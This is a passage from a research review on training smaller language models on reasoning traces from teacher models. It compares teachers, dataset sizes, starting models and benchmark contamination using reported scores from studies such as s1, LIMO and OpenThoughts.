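A student model can also learn its teacher's mistakes. Guha and colleagues tried Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus as a teacher for programming questions. Phi often leaves out the markers that a grading program uses to find where the code begins, so it scored below 4% on all their programming tests. Their student, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, averaged 17.3% on three of these tests before training and 0.5% after training on Phi's traces. The student had probably learned to leave out the markers too.

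### The same thousand questions with two teachers

A week after releasing s1, Muennighoff and colleagues released s1.1. They kept the 1,000 questions in s1K, the starting model and the training procedure, but replaced the traces with new ones from R1. The table gives scores from early 2025, without budget forcing.

| Teacher | Traces graded correct (%) | AIME 2024 (%) | AIME 2025 (%) | MATH500 (%) | GPQA Diamond (%) |
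|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 53.6 | 50.0 | 26.7 | 92.6 | 56.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 63.0 | 56.7 | 50.0 | 94.4 | 60.6 |

R1's traces gave better results on all four tests. The largest difference was on AIME 2025, where the R1-taught model answered seven more of the 30 questions correctly. A sign test gives p = 0.016 if it gained seven questions and lost none, but p = 0.07 if it gained nine and lost two. The gap on AIME 2024 was only two questions.

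This is the cleanest test of a teacher at this scale, because the choice of questions can't explain any of the difference. If anything, the choice favoured Gemini. The 384 questions from trusted sources were chosen because Gemini had answered them correctly, and most of the others because it had written long traces for them.

R1's traces were also more often correct, but this probably explains little of the gain. Li and colleagues found that training entirely on wrong traces reduced performance only slightly, and the two sets here differ by 94 correct traces in a thousand.

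Trace length is a more serious alternative explanation. R1's traces may well have been longer, and Muennighoff and colleagues did not match the two sets for total tokens. Their budget-forcing results suggest that working for longer accounts for part of the gap. Making the Gemini-taught model continue by adding "Wait" four times raised its AIME 2024 score to 56.7%, level with the R1-taught model. It also raised its AIME 2025 score to 36.7%, which narrowed a seven-question gap by three. Adding "Wait" once or twice did not change the R1-taught model's AIME scores, perhaps because R1's traces had already taught it to work for long enough.

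Guha and colleagues list a wider gap on AIME 2025, 60.0% for the model taught by R1 and 26.7% for the one taught by Gemini. Their other scores for these two models match the s1 results with budget forcing, but 26.7% is the result without it. The s1 scores in the table are a comparison of the teachers on equal terms.

### Teacher and selection side by side

Liu and colleagues used both teachers' traces in their AIR experiments, so their results also show how the effect of the teacher compares with the effect of selection. The table gives correct answers out of 60 on the two AIME exams.

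| Questions | Gemini's traces | R1's traces | Gain from changing the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random 1,000 | 15 | 26 | 11 |
| s1K | 23 | 32 | 9 |
| Selection gain | 8 | 6 | |

Fine-tuning on the random thousand questions with R1's traces led to more correct answers than fine-tuning on s1K with Gemini's. Switching from Gemini's traces to R1's raised the average score across both AIME exams, MATH500 and GPQA Diamond by 12.2 points for the random questions and 9.0 for s1K. Both gains were larger than the gain from selecting questions, whichever teacher wrote the traces.

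Changing the teacher raised scores more than selecting examples did, but only by a few AIME questions, and each score comes from a single training run. The s1K scores exactly match those in the s1 appendix, so Liu and colleagues probably copied them and evaluated only the random models. This affects the selection gains more than the teacher gains, since each teacher gain compares two models evaluated by the same group.

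### Two sets of 17,000

Comparing Sky-T1 and Bespoke-32B in the s1 results appears to offer another test of the teacher's effect. Both models have 32 billion parameters and were trained on about 17,000 examples, but according to Muennighoff and colleagues, Sky-T1's traces came from QwQ-32B-Preview and Bespoke's from R1.

| Model | Teacher | Teacher's AIME 2024 score (%) | AIME 2024 (%) | MATH500 (%) | GPQA Diamond (%) |
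|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sky-T1 | QwQ-32B-Preview | 50.0 | 43.3 | 82.4 | 56.8 |
| Bespoke-32B | DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8 | 63.3 | 93.0 | 58.1 |

The two sets are similar in size and probably share some question sources. In the 2025 version of their paper, Guha and colleagues describe starting from Bespoke's 17,000 examples and adding more questions "from the same question sources" as Sky-T1, which include several collections of programming problems. The sets may still differ in which questions they use, in what proportions, and how they were filtered. The comparison therefore resembles the one between s1K's two teachers, but with less control over factors other than the teacher.

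The scores are also less comparable than they look, because each group evaluated its own model. When Guha and colleagues tested Sky-T1 with repeated attempts, it averaged 30.7% on AIME 2024, below the 43.3% its makers reported. The s1 model trained on Gemini's traces also dropped, from 50.0% to 35.0%. That test did not include Bespoke-32B, whose score might have dropped too.

In the same test, Sky-T1 wrote shorter answers than the s1 model. It used about 1,800 tokens on AIME questions it got right and 3,300 on those it got wrong, compared with 5,000 and 7,500 for s1. A model trained on R1's answers would normally write much longer ones than Sky-T1 did, so switching the teacher from QwQ-32B-Preview to R1 probably changed both the content and the length of the reasoning. The six-question gap is consistent with the s1 result but adds little independent evidence about the size of the teacher's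 effect.

### Two versions of LIMO

The first LIMO model scored 57.1% on AIME 2024 with 817 examples, and Ye and colleagues report 63.3% for its successor with 800. For the successor, the group added QwQ-32B, a later model than the preview version used for Sky-T1, as a teacher alongside R1 and R1's 32-billion-parameter distillate. It also changed the pool of problems and the rule for selecting from it, so the 6-point gain can't be attributed to the teachers alone.

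The evaluation also changed. The revised score averages four attempts at each of 30 questions, or 120 answers. The earlier score of 57.1% must come from a different number of attempts, because 57.1% of 120 is not a whole number. This is the easiest change to rule out, because the later model also did better when Xiao and colleagues tested both under identical conditions.

The larger token volume of the revised set could explain much of the improvement. Ye and colleagues also trained on just the 400 top-ranked examples from the revised pool and reached 57.5%, almost the same as the first model, which was trained on the original 817. At the average length, those 400 examples would contain about 4.4 million tokens, compared with 5.1 million in the original set. The true figure is probably somewhat higher because the ranking favours long traces, so the two sets contain roughly the same amount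 of text.

The extra length may come from the new teacher, the scoring rule, or harder problems. The dataset improved between the two versions, but comparing them can't show how much of the improvement came from any one change. To measure the teacher's share, the group would need to generate traces for the new 800 problems with the earlier teachers.

### The best solver and the best teacher

OpenThoughts provides a larger comparison of teachers with fewer confounds. Guha and colleagues used the same sampling settings to generate answers from QwQ-32B, DeepSeek-R1 and Phi-4-reasoning-plus to questions in each of three subjects. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 31,600 examples from each teacher. For each subject, the table compares each teacher's average test score with that of the student trained on its answers.

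| Teacher | Mathematics: teacher (%) | Mathematics: student (%) | Code: teacher (%) | Code: student (%) | Science: teacher (%) | Science: student (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 89.2 | 71.6 | 59.9 | 29.5 | 67.5 | 48.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 88.1 | 62.5 | 58.8 | 27.2 | 83.0 | 49.0 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 85.4 | 49.0 | 2.2 | 0.5 | 75.2 | 36.4 |
| None (starting model) | – | 46.3 | – | 17.3 | – | 29.3 |

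QwQ-32B was a better teacher than R1, although R1 scored highest over all eight tests, with 75.8% against QwQ-32B's 72.8%. QwQ-32B's students led R1's on the eight-test average by 3.6 points after training on mathematics questions and by 3.2 after training on science questions. For code, the lead was 1.9 or 6.2 points, depending on which of the paper's two scores for R1's student is used. The higher score, which gives the 1.9-point lead, is identical to that of an earlier run that used the best answer filter, so it may be a tougher baseline.

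Guha and colleagues conclude that a better-performing model is not necessarily a better teacher. The comparison between R1 and QwQ-32B supports this less strongly than the overall averages suggest. QwQ-32B was itself slightly better than R1 at solving mathematics and code problems. R1 was far better at science, but when the students were trained on science questions, R1's student did no worse than QwQ-32B's on the science tests. The overall lead of QwQ-32B's student came from the mathematics and programming tests.

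Phi is a stronger example. It matched R1 on AIME 2024 and scored 68.0% on AIME 2025, higher than both other teachers. But its mathematics traces raised the student's score on the mathematics tests by only 2.7 points, compared with 25.3 points for QwQ-32B's traces. After training on Phi's science traces, the student averaged 21.7% over the eight tests, 9.5 points lower than before training. Missing code markers can't explain the poor mathematics results, and the paper doesn't identify another cause. The shared sampling settings may have suited Phi badly.

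Claude 3.7 Sonnet shows a similar mismatch on s1K. A model trained on its traces for the 1,000 questions scored 40.0% on AIME 2024, 87.0% on MATH500 and 51.5% on GPQA Diamond, lower than models trained on Gemini's or R1's traces. Claude also had the lowest AIME 2024 score of the three teachers, at 51.3% even with its largest thinking budget. But on GPQA Diamond, Claude scored about 76%, ahead of R1's 71.5%, while its student scored 9 points below R1's. A benchmark score measures whether a teacher reaches correct answers, and a student may gain more from a weaker solver that writes out more of its search.

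Trace length may still explain QwQ-32B's success as a teacher. QwQ-32B wrote the traces for the final OpenThoughts dataset, and a random sample of 12,000 examples from it averaged 11,600 tokens. Guha and colleagues don't report how long R1's traces were on the same questions.

### Small students and strong teachers

How much a student gains from a teacher also depends on the student's size. *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2025) reports that models with up to 3 billion parameters do not consistently benefit from long traces or larger teachers, and do better with shorter, simpler reasoning. This is a different group from the Li and colleagues who trained on wrong traces.

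The LIMO results are consistent with this. Ye and colleagues trained five Qwen2.5 models on the same 800 examples with the same recipe. The 3-billion-parameter model scored 2.5% on AIME 2024, or three correct answers in 120 attempts, while the 32-billion-parameter model scored 63.3% and the 72-billion-parameter model 68.3%. The study did not also train the smallest model on shorter traces or easier problems, so it does not show whether that model would have learned more from another teacher. The problems may also have been too hard for it, since LIMO keeps only those that a much larger reasoning model rarely solved.

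Bespoke's dataset gives a sharper contrast because R1 was the teacher for both students. The 32-billion-parameter student scored 63.3% on AIME 2024. Guha and colleagues report 14.3% for the 7-billion-parameter student, compared with 15.0% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct without this training. The smaller student did better than Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on AIME 2025 and GPQA Diamond, but worse on LiveCodeBench, where it scored 27.4% compared with 36.2%.

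A 7-billion-parameter student can still learn a great deal from a strong teacher. Guha and colleagues raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to 69.0% on AIME 2024 by fine-tuning it on 1.2 million traces from QwQ-32B. Students of this size seem to have trouble with strong teachers partly because they need many more examples. A thousand well-chosen traces may be enough for a large student but far too few for a small one under any selection rule.

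### Teaching an ability or releasing it

All these teacher effects are compatible with a version of the superficial alignment hypothesis. A teacher might supply only a format, such as long reasoning with frequent checks, that lets the student use an ability it already had.

Several findings fit this reading. More than a third of R1's traces for s1K failed the correctness check, but the student trained on them still improved greatly, much as other students did after training on corrupted traces. Adding the word "Wait", which has no mathematical content, closed part of the gap between the student trained on Gemini's traces and the one trained on R1's. The 3-billion-parameter model's failure on LIMO also fits, because learning a format can't bring out an ability the model lacks.

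In a less clear case, Guha and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B to label US Supreme Court opinions as conservative, liberal or neither. R1 labelled 2,000 cases five times each, and the group kept the traces that agreed with the majority, without using any expert labels. Training on these traces raised the model's score from 27.1% to 81.9%, above R1's own 73.9%. Random guessing would score about 33%, so the starting model probably failed partly because of how it formatted its answers. The student may have surpassed R1 by drawing on its own knowledge, but the majority vote also removed some of R1's mistakes, so the student learned from better labels than a single attempt by R1 would provide.

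The differences between good teachers are harder to explain by format alone. R1 and QwQ-32B both write long traces that explore a problem before answering, but their students' scores differed by 9 points on the mathematics tests. If students needed only that general format, the two teachers should have worked about equally well. Expanding "format" to include how long to persist with an approach and which checks to make would account for the gap, but those habits are a large part of what most people mean by being able to reason.

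Muennighoff and colleagues also sampled 64 answers to each question from the starting model, without further training, and took the most common one. This did not match the model trained on s1K. The result is some evidence against the idea that the starting model already had the ability, but a majority vote finds a correct answer only if it is the most frequent. Counting the questions that the starting model solved at least once in 64 attempts would be a fairer test.

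The 7-billion-parameter student's results are the hardest to reconcile with the view that fine-tuning only teaches a format that releases an existing ability. The student gained nothing on AIME 2024 from 17,000 of R1's traces but improved greatly with 1.2 million traces from QwQ-32B. The teachers and questions also differ, but 17,000 demonstrations should have been plenty if the student only needed to learn the format.

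## How much depends on the starting model

Fine-tuning on the 17,000 R1 traces greatly improved a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model but did not raise the AIME 2024 score of a related 7-billion-parameter model. *A Survey of Test Time Scaling for Reasoning* (2025) also notes that the gain from fine-tuning on long traces varies greatly between starting models. Measuring this dependence requires fine-tuning different models on the same data and testing each one before and after training, which few experiments do.

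### LIMO on two generations of Qwen

Ye and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and an older model, Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, on the same LIMO examples. They say the two models have the same architecture and number of parameters, but that the newer one was pretrained on much better mathematical and programming data. The table gives the results from the first version of the paper.

| Starting model | AIME 2024 before (%) | AIME 2024 after (%) | MATH500 before (%) | MATH500 after (%) |
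|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-32B-Chat | – | 10.0 | – | 60.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 16.5 | 57.1 | 79.4 | 94.8 |

With the revised set of 800 examples, the AIME scores were 9.2% and 63.3%.

The group stresses the 47.1-point gap between the two fine-tuned models on AIME. That gap includes whatever lead Qwen2.5 had before training, so it overstates how differently the models responded to the data. Measuring the data's effect requires each model's scores before and after training, but the comparison leaves out the older model's starting scores.

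This matters little on AIME, because Qwen1.5's score can't have started below zero. It therefore gained at most 10 points, while Qwen2.5 gained 40.6, so the same examples raised the newer model's score at least four times as much.

On MATH500, Qwen1.5's missing starting score could reverse the result. Qwen2.5 gained 15.4 points, and Qwen1.5 gained more than that if it started below 45%. Qwen2.5 still improved more when measured by the share of errors that training removed. Its errors fell by 75%, while Qwen1.5's would have fallen by only 60% even if it had started at zero.

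The two models were also trained differently to become assistants after pretraining, so the experiment doesn't show that pretraining data caused the whole difference.

Even when a paper reports a starting score, that score can understate the model's ability. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) fine-tuned several Qwen2.5 base models, which have had no training as assistants, on 20,000 mathematical reasoning traces. One of the small models scored 3.9% on MATH500 before fine-tuning, with responses averaging about 29,000 tokens. After 20 training steps it scored 33.6%. It is unlikely to have learned that much mathematics in 20 steps. More likely, it had been producing long responses without giving an answer, and much of the gain probably came from learning to finish.

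### Model size

Larger Qwen2.5 models scored far higher on AIME 2024 after training on LIMO, although the 72-billion-parameter model got only six more answers right in 120 attempts than the 32-billion-parameter model. These are scores after training, so they don't show how much each model improved. The 3-billion-parameter model scored 2.5%, so training raised its score by at most 2.5 points and may have lowered it.

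Other small Qwen models did get worse, so starting from a Qwen2.5 model evidently doesn't guarantee improvement. *Not All Preferences Deserve Gradients* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Instruct models on Light-R1, another set of reasoning traces. The versions with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters improved with each epoch, but even their best average scores were lower than before fine-tuning. The 7-billion-parameter version improved overall but scored lower on two of the tests.

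The smallest dataset in this literature shows a similar threshold. Du, Kisačanin and colleagues (2025), in *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation*, fine-tuned the base model Qwen2.5-32B on traces by QwQ-32B-Preview. They tested the fine-tuned model on 256 competition problems from 2024 and 2025, with 64 attempts at each, so their scores are much steadier than most AIME results.

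| Model | Average over single attempts (%) | Majority vote of 64 attempts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, 20 traces | 17.1 | 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, 50 traces | 19.3 | 33.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct, no traces | 11.7 | 16.1 |

Fine-tuning on twenty traces was enough for the model to outperform a specialist math model more than twice its size. Du and colleagues report that the same data did not work on the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions, and they ran all their remaining experiments on the larger model.

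The group defines reasoning behaviour as clearly beating a much larger model that doesn't reason at length, so "did not work" means that the smaller models failed to clearly beat the 72-billion-parameter specialist, not that they failed to improve on their own starting scores. A 14-billion-parameter model that rose from 4% to 11% would count as a failure. The experiment shows that a larger model reaches a high score with fewer examples, but it doesn't show that the smaller ones learned nothing.

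### Qwen and Llama on the same traces

In NaturalThoughts, Li and colleagues at Meta fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 10,000 randomly chosen examples with traces by R1, and they reported both models' starting scores.

| Test | Llama before (%) | Llama after (%) | Llama's gain (points) | Qwen before (%) | Qwen after (%) | Qwen's gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
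| MATH500 | 49.1 | 61.3 | 12.2 | 69.7 | 79.0 | 9.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | 29.0 | 37.6 | 8.6 | 34.1 | 41.8 | 7.7 |
| MMLU-Pro | 47.7 | 57.8 | 10.1 | 56.5 | 59.7 | 3.2 |
| SuperGPQA | 21.9 | 28.8 | 6.9 | 29.5 | 31.2 | 1.7 |

Qwen scored higher than Llama on every test after training, but Llama improved more on each one. A paper that reported only the final scores would give the impression that the training data had helped Qwen more.

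Llama had more room to improve, which partly explains this. Measured by the share of errors removed, Qwen did better on MATH500 (31% against 24%), the two models were level on GPQA Diamond, and Llama was well ahead on the other two benchmarks. If Qwen models respond unusually well to reasoning traces, the advantage appears only in mathematics in these results.

The best-known small sets also help Llama. Fine-tuning on s1K with R1's traces raised its MATH500 score from 49.1% to 59.4%, and fine-tuning on the 817 LIMO examples raised it to 56.5%. Both sets also improved the other three scores. The closest result for Qwen is Hochlehnert and colleagues' independent test of s1.1-7B, which is Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fine-tuned on much the same data. It scored 80.8%, up from 77.1% before fine-tuning. Llama's errors fell by 20% with s1K and Qwen's by 16%, though two groups did the training and testing,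 with different settings.

So s1K and LIMO are of some use outside the Qwen family. But s1K's thousand examples did not make up for the difference in starting model. After fine-tuning on them, Llama still scored 10 points lower than Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did in the same study without fine-tuning on any reasoning traces.

Li and colleagues also evaluated Llama and Qwen after fine-tuning on mathematical, programming and science examples from OpenThoughts. Llama trailed Qwen on MATH500 by 20.6 points before training, 10.9 after 10,000 examples and 5.9 after 100,000. Qwen was approaching 90% by then and had little room to improve, which explains some of the narrowing, but Llama also gained 33 points. At least on this test, the starting model matters most when the training set is small.

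Most recent work on other models starts with ones that already reason at length. *CHIMERA* (2026) fine-tuned two small Qwen reasoning models and a Llama model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1 on the same compact synthetic dataset. The Qwen models improved on most tests and the Llama model on all six. But DeepSeek had already trained that Llama model on many of R1's traces, so its result can't show how a Llama model without that training would respond to a small fine-tuning set.

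### Four explanations

Ye and colleagues prefer to explain the results by better pretraining in mathematics. A model can't use a theorem it hasn't learned, however long it reasons, and AIME problems require a lot of technique. This explanation fits the failure of Qwen1.5 and of the smallest Qwen2.5 model. But the quantity of mathematical text can't fully explain the results. By the group's own account, Llama 3 trained on 3.7 trillion tokens for mathematical reasoning, yet its 8-billion-parameter version starts 20 points behind Qwen on MATH500. The kind of mathematical text probably matters too.

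A second possibility is that some models already have the habits that reasoning traces demonstrate. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, looked for four of them in base models:

- verification, or checking intermediate results
- backtracking, or abandoning an approach that fails
- setting subgoals
- backward chaining, or working back from the desired result

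The test was Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. It needs search but very little mathematical knowledge. Before any training on the puzzle, Qwen-2.5-3B showed all four habits far more often than Llama-3.2-3B. Even Llama-3.1-70B rarely backtracked.

The two small models began with similarly low scores, but after identical reinforcement learning Qwen reached about 60% and Llama about 30%. When Gandhi and colleagues first fine-tuned Llama on examples of the habits written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it matched Qwen after the same reinforcement learning. Examples with wrong answers worked as well as correct ones, but filler text of the same length left Llama at 30% to 35%. Further pretraining on mathematical text from the web, chosen for these habits, also let Llama match Qwen's progress.

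These experiments are strong evidence that the habits a model starts with affect how much it gains from reinforcement learning, which can only strengthen what the model sometimes does already. They are weaker evidence about supervised fine-tuning, which shows the model what to do. If a small dataset supplies the habits, a model that lacks them might gain more from it than one that already has them. The habits are also not sufficient. Qwen-2.5-3B had them, but the Qwen2.5 model of that size fine-tuned on LIMO still solved almost no AIME problems.

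Training after pretraining can supply such habits too. *How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?* (2026) compared Qwen3-8B, which had already been trained to reason, with Qwen3-8B-Base, which had only the same pretraining. After both were fine-tuned on the same programming data, the base version scored about 18% lower. It also scored 11% lower than the reasoning version had before fine-tuning, so the small dataset did not replace the training the base version lacked. These are again final scores, and the base version may well have gained more from fine-tuning.

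### Contamination of the tests

The third explanation is that Qwen models' training data included the test questions. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, checked this on models as released. (They are not the Wu and colleagues who searched for data recipes.) They gave the models the first 60% of each question and counted how often the models reproduced the rest word for word.

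| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B (%) | Qwen2.5-7B (%) | Llama3.1-8B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 54.6 | 21.2 | 3.8 |
| AMC, a competition below AIME | 42.2 | 33.7 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 edition | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The Qwen models must have seen many of these questions in training, because nobody can guess the last two-fifths of a competition problem exactly. The drop to zero on tests newer than the models is hard to explain any other way. Qwen2.5-Math-7B also correctly answered 53.6% of the truncated MATH500 questions, compared with 2.4% for Llama.

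The same paper's better-known results come from reinforcement learning. Rewarding answers at random raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH500 but did not help Llama. On newly generated arithmetic problems, which no model could have memorised, only correct rewards gave a steady improvement. Wu and colleagues conclude that random rewards had prompted Qwen to recall stored answers. Supervised fine-tuning on reasoning traces involves no rewards, so this finding doesn't directly apply to it, but the audit of the untrained models does, since s1 and LIMO used Qwen2.5 models and some of the same tests.

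Contamination inflates Qwen's score both before and after fine-tuning, so it can explain a larger gain only if training on long traces makes memorised answers easier to retrieve. If it does, and if the older Qwen1.5 had memorised nothing, contamination could account for about 13 to 20 points of the difference in gains, because the audited models completed four to six of the 30 AIME 2024 questions. Qwen2.5's gain from LIMO exceeded Qwen1.5's by at least 30 points. The estimate for contamination is only a rough limit, because a 32-billion-parameter model may remember more than the 7-billion-parameter ones in the audit, and a model can know an answer without knowing the question's exact wording.

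Memorised answers can't account for most of the improvement in Qwen2.5, because its models gained more on newer tests than on AIME 2024. The s1.1-7B model gained twice as much on AIME 2025, where the audit found no memorised questions. Ye and colleagues compiled several tests from recent Chinese examinations to reduce the risk of contamination, and their first model rose from 27.3% to 75.4% on problems from the 2024 Chinese High School Mathematics League. Memorisation still makes comparisons with other model families on MATH500 and AIME 2024 unreliable. Testing the fine-tuned Qwen1.5 on the same Chinese problems would have shown whether its deficit persists on questions that neither model had seen.

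### Filters built with Qwen

The last explanation is that the data's difficulty was judged relative to Qwen2.5, since the filters for s1K and the revised LIMO set both relied on Qwen models' failures. A LIMO problem may be far too hard for a weaker model, and the questions may not cover what a model with different gaps in its knowledge most needs to practise.

Qwen models were also among the teachers in both versions of LIMO. Dang and colleagues found that small models learn better, at least at first, from text to which they already assign high probability. A Qwen student presumably assigns higher probability to another Qwen model's reasoning than Llama does.

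The better dataset seems to depend on the student model, which fits this account. On Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, s1K with R1's traces did about as well as the first LIMO set on AIME 2024 and MATH500, and about 6 points worse on GPQA Diamond. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, s1K scored 1 to 3 points higher than LIMO on all four tests. If so, "quality" is partly a property of the match between dataset and student. But the Llama model is also a quarter of the size of the Qwen model, and different groups tested the two.

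A group could test the filters directly by applying the s1K procedure twice to the same pool, once removing questions that Qwen models solve and once removing questions that Llama models solve. It would then fine-tune both families on both sets and on random subsets. If a filter works best for the family used to build it, each family should improve more over the random subsets with its own set than with the other. None of the experiments above did this, so a selection gain measured on Qwen2.5 may not hold for other models.

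### Does dependence show that the ability was already there?

Ye and colleagues take the weak result on Qwen1.5 as support for their view that a few examples bring out knowledge acquired in pretraining. Their view does predict this result, because if fine-tuning only brings out an existing ability, a model with less of that ability should gain less.

The trouble is that the opposite view predicts the same thing. Someone who knows algebra gets more out of the first chapter of a calculus book than someone who doesn't, and this doesn't mean that they already knew calculus. A better starting model should learn new material faster too. Write E for "the examples released an existing ability", L for "the examples taught a new one", and D for the observed dependence on the starting model. Then

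P(E | D) ÷ P(L | D) = [P(D | E) ÷ P(D | L)] × [P(E) ÷ P(L)].

If dependence is about equally likely under both views, the term in the first brackets is close to 1, so observing it hardly changes the odds.

The amount of training data is better evidence for elicitation. The twenty traces that changed Qwen2.5-32B contain only about 70,000 tokens, too few to hold much new mathematics. Du and colleagues reason the same way and conclude that the model changed its strategy. Li and colleagues (the group that scrambled reasoning traces) make a related argument. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct with LoRA, which here trained fewer than 5% as many parameters as the model has, and it did about as well as ordinary fine-tuning. Earlier work had found LoRA much weaker for teaching facts, so they suggest that the traces teach a pattern of reasoning rather than deep knowledge. Still, 5% of 32 billion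 parameters is 1.6 billion, which is plenty for learning new behavior.

Other results suggest that models can learn new behavior from small datasets. Llama-3.2-3B hardly ever backtracked until Gandhi and colleagues fine-tuned it on examples of backtracking, so it seems unlikely that the examples only brought out an existing habit. The same examples might bring out the habit in Qwen but teach it to Llama. Qwen2.5-32B scored 5.4% with Du and colleagues' 20 traces in its prompt, compared with 17.1% after fine-tuning on them. This is weak evidence against elicitation, since demonstrations in the prompt might be enough if the model already had the ability. The evidence is weak because a prompt of around 70,000 tokens could easily confuse a model.

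Repeated sampling before training gives a more direct test. If a model solves a question with probability p on each attempt, the chance that it succeeds at least once in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If the starting model solves a question in 0.5% of attempts, a thousand attempts will almost certainly include a success. If fine-tuning then raises that rate to 60%, it has made an existing solution much more likely. The case for learning is much stronger if the model solves questions after training that it never solved in thousands of attempts before. AIME is a poor test of this because its answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a thousand random guesses would include the right one 63% of the time. The questions would need answers that are hard to guess, or someone would have to check the working.

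That test still leaves open why one model gains more than another. To separate latent ability from faster learning, researchers could add material that cannot have been in any model's pretraining data, such as invented operations whose rules appear only in the training examples. They would fine-tune two starting models on small sets of this material and, separately, on ordinary reasoning traces, then compare the gains at several set sizes. Gains on the invented material would measure how fast each model learns. If Qwen2.5 led Llama by as much on the invented material as on the reasoning traces, faster learning could explain its advantage. If the two learned the invented rules equally fast and Qwen2.5 still gained far more from LIMO, the difference would have to come from something it already had. The rules would need to be quite unlike ordinary algebra, because otherwise a model strong in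 algebra would have a latent advantage on the invented material too.

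## Whether much larger datasets do better

The argument for small datasets is that about a thousand examples are enough for a large gain and that further examples add little or nothing. If f(n) is the score after training on n examples and f(0) is the starting model's score, the first claim is that f(1,000) − f(0) is large, and the second is that f(100,000) − f(1,000) is close to zero.

Suppose a model scores 20% before training, 50% after a thousand examples, and 10 points more for every tenfold increase after that. The first claim would then be true and the second false. A plot of the score against the number of examples would always seem to be levelling off, because each further 10 points takes ten times as much data as the last.

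### LIMA's flat grades

Zhou and colleagues made the second claim about chat data in 2023. They trained the same small LLaMA model as in their quality test on larger and larger samples of filtered Stack Exchange answers, and again used GPT-3.5 as the grader. The average helpfulness grade stayed flat as the training set grew 16-fold. If the smallest set had 2,000 examples, as in their other ablations, the largest had 32,000.

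Grading answers for helpfulness could easily miss a gain in ability. The test prompts came from the researchers and from a Reddit forum for general questions, and included requests for advice and creative writing. A model that had improved at algebra would have had little chance to show it, and GPT-3.5 was not a reliable judge of difficult reasoning. The training answers also contained few long attempts at hard problems, so the model may have had little ability to gain from them. The result supports only the narrow conclusion that a few thousand forum answers teach a model to write in the style of a good forum answer.

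The group also found that people preferred LIMA's responses to those of a 65-billion-parameter model trained on all of Alpaca. This is weak evidence about the effect of dataset size, because the two sets also differ in who wrote the responses. Zhou and colleagues conclude that adding examples may not help unless the prompts also become more varied.

### The s1 pool and DeepSeek's 800,000 examples

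In the s1 ablation, training on the full pool gave 53.3% on AIME 2024, one question more than s1K's 50.0%, and used about 56 times the GPU time. Muennighoff and colleagues conclude that the full pool offers no substantial gain over their selection. Their confidence interval for the difference runs from −13.3 to 20.0 points, so the true effect could be a considerable loss or a considerable gain. The interval is consistent with the full-pool model answering four questions that the s1K model missed and missing three that the s1K model answered correctly.

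Training on 59 times as many examples gained five questions on AIME, 2.2 points on MATH500 and 6.1 points on GPQA Diamond over the random thousand. Selecting the thousand examples, as s1K does, gained four questions, 2.4 points and 5.6 points over the same random thousand. On this pool, good selection therefore helped about as much as the extra data. This supports selection, but it doesn't show that data beyond a thousand examples has no value. Both comparisons also depend on the same single random draw.

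DeepSeek's distillation of R1 into Qwen2.5-32B used about 800,000 examples and reached 72.6% on AIME 2024. Muennighoff and colleagues leave open whether a thousand examples could match that. Their own model, trained on the thousand examples in s1K, scored 22.6 points lower, but part of that gap comes from the teacher, since s1K used reasoning traces from Gemini rather than R1. With R1's traces for the same questions, the gap falls to 15.9 points on AIME and 1.5 on GPQA Diamond, and it disappears on MATH500.

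Each group tested its own model, so even the 15.9 points are uncertain. *Climbing the Ladder of Reasoning* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested the best-known models under the same conditions, with eight attempts at each AIME 2024 question. All the models below are fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-32B. The LIMO model is the first version, because the second came out after the test.

| Model | Training examples | Score reported elsewhere (%) | Score in the common test (%) |
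|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0 | 16.5 to 26.7 | 14.6 |
| s1, Gemini's traces | 1,000 | 50.0 | 35.8 |
| s1.1, R1's traces | 1,000 | 56.7 | 56.3 |
| LIMO | 817 | 57.1 | 53.8 |
| OpenThinker-32B | 114,000 | 66.0 | 64.2 |
| R1-Distill-32B | 800,000 | 72.6 | 64.2 |
| OpenThinker2-32B | about 1 million | – | 71.7 |

In the common test, R1-Distill led s1.1 by only 8 points. The group sampled answers at temperature 1, which makes word choice more random than the 0.6 or 0.7 that others used, and this may have hurt some models more than others. Still, the models trained on the three large datasets all did better than those trained on the three small ones. Training on a thousand examples with R1's traces produced most of the improvement over the starting model, and the models trained on larger sets scored 8 to 15 points higher than s1.1.

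### LIMO against OpenThoughts-114k

Ye and colleagues make the stronger claim that their 800 examples beat a dataset more than a hundred times as large. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on OpenThoughts-114k, which contains 89,000 mathematics examples, 20,000 in programming, 4,000 in science and 1,000 puzzles, all with traces from R1. That model scored 50.2% on AIME 2024, compared with 63.3% for the revised LIMO model. Over ten tests, it averaged 58.3% and the LIMO model averaged 78.1%.

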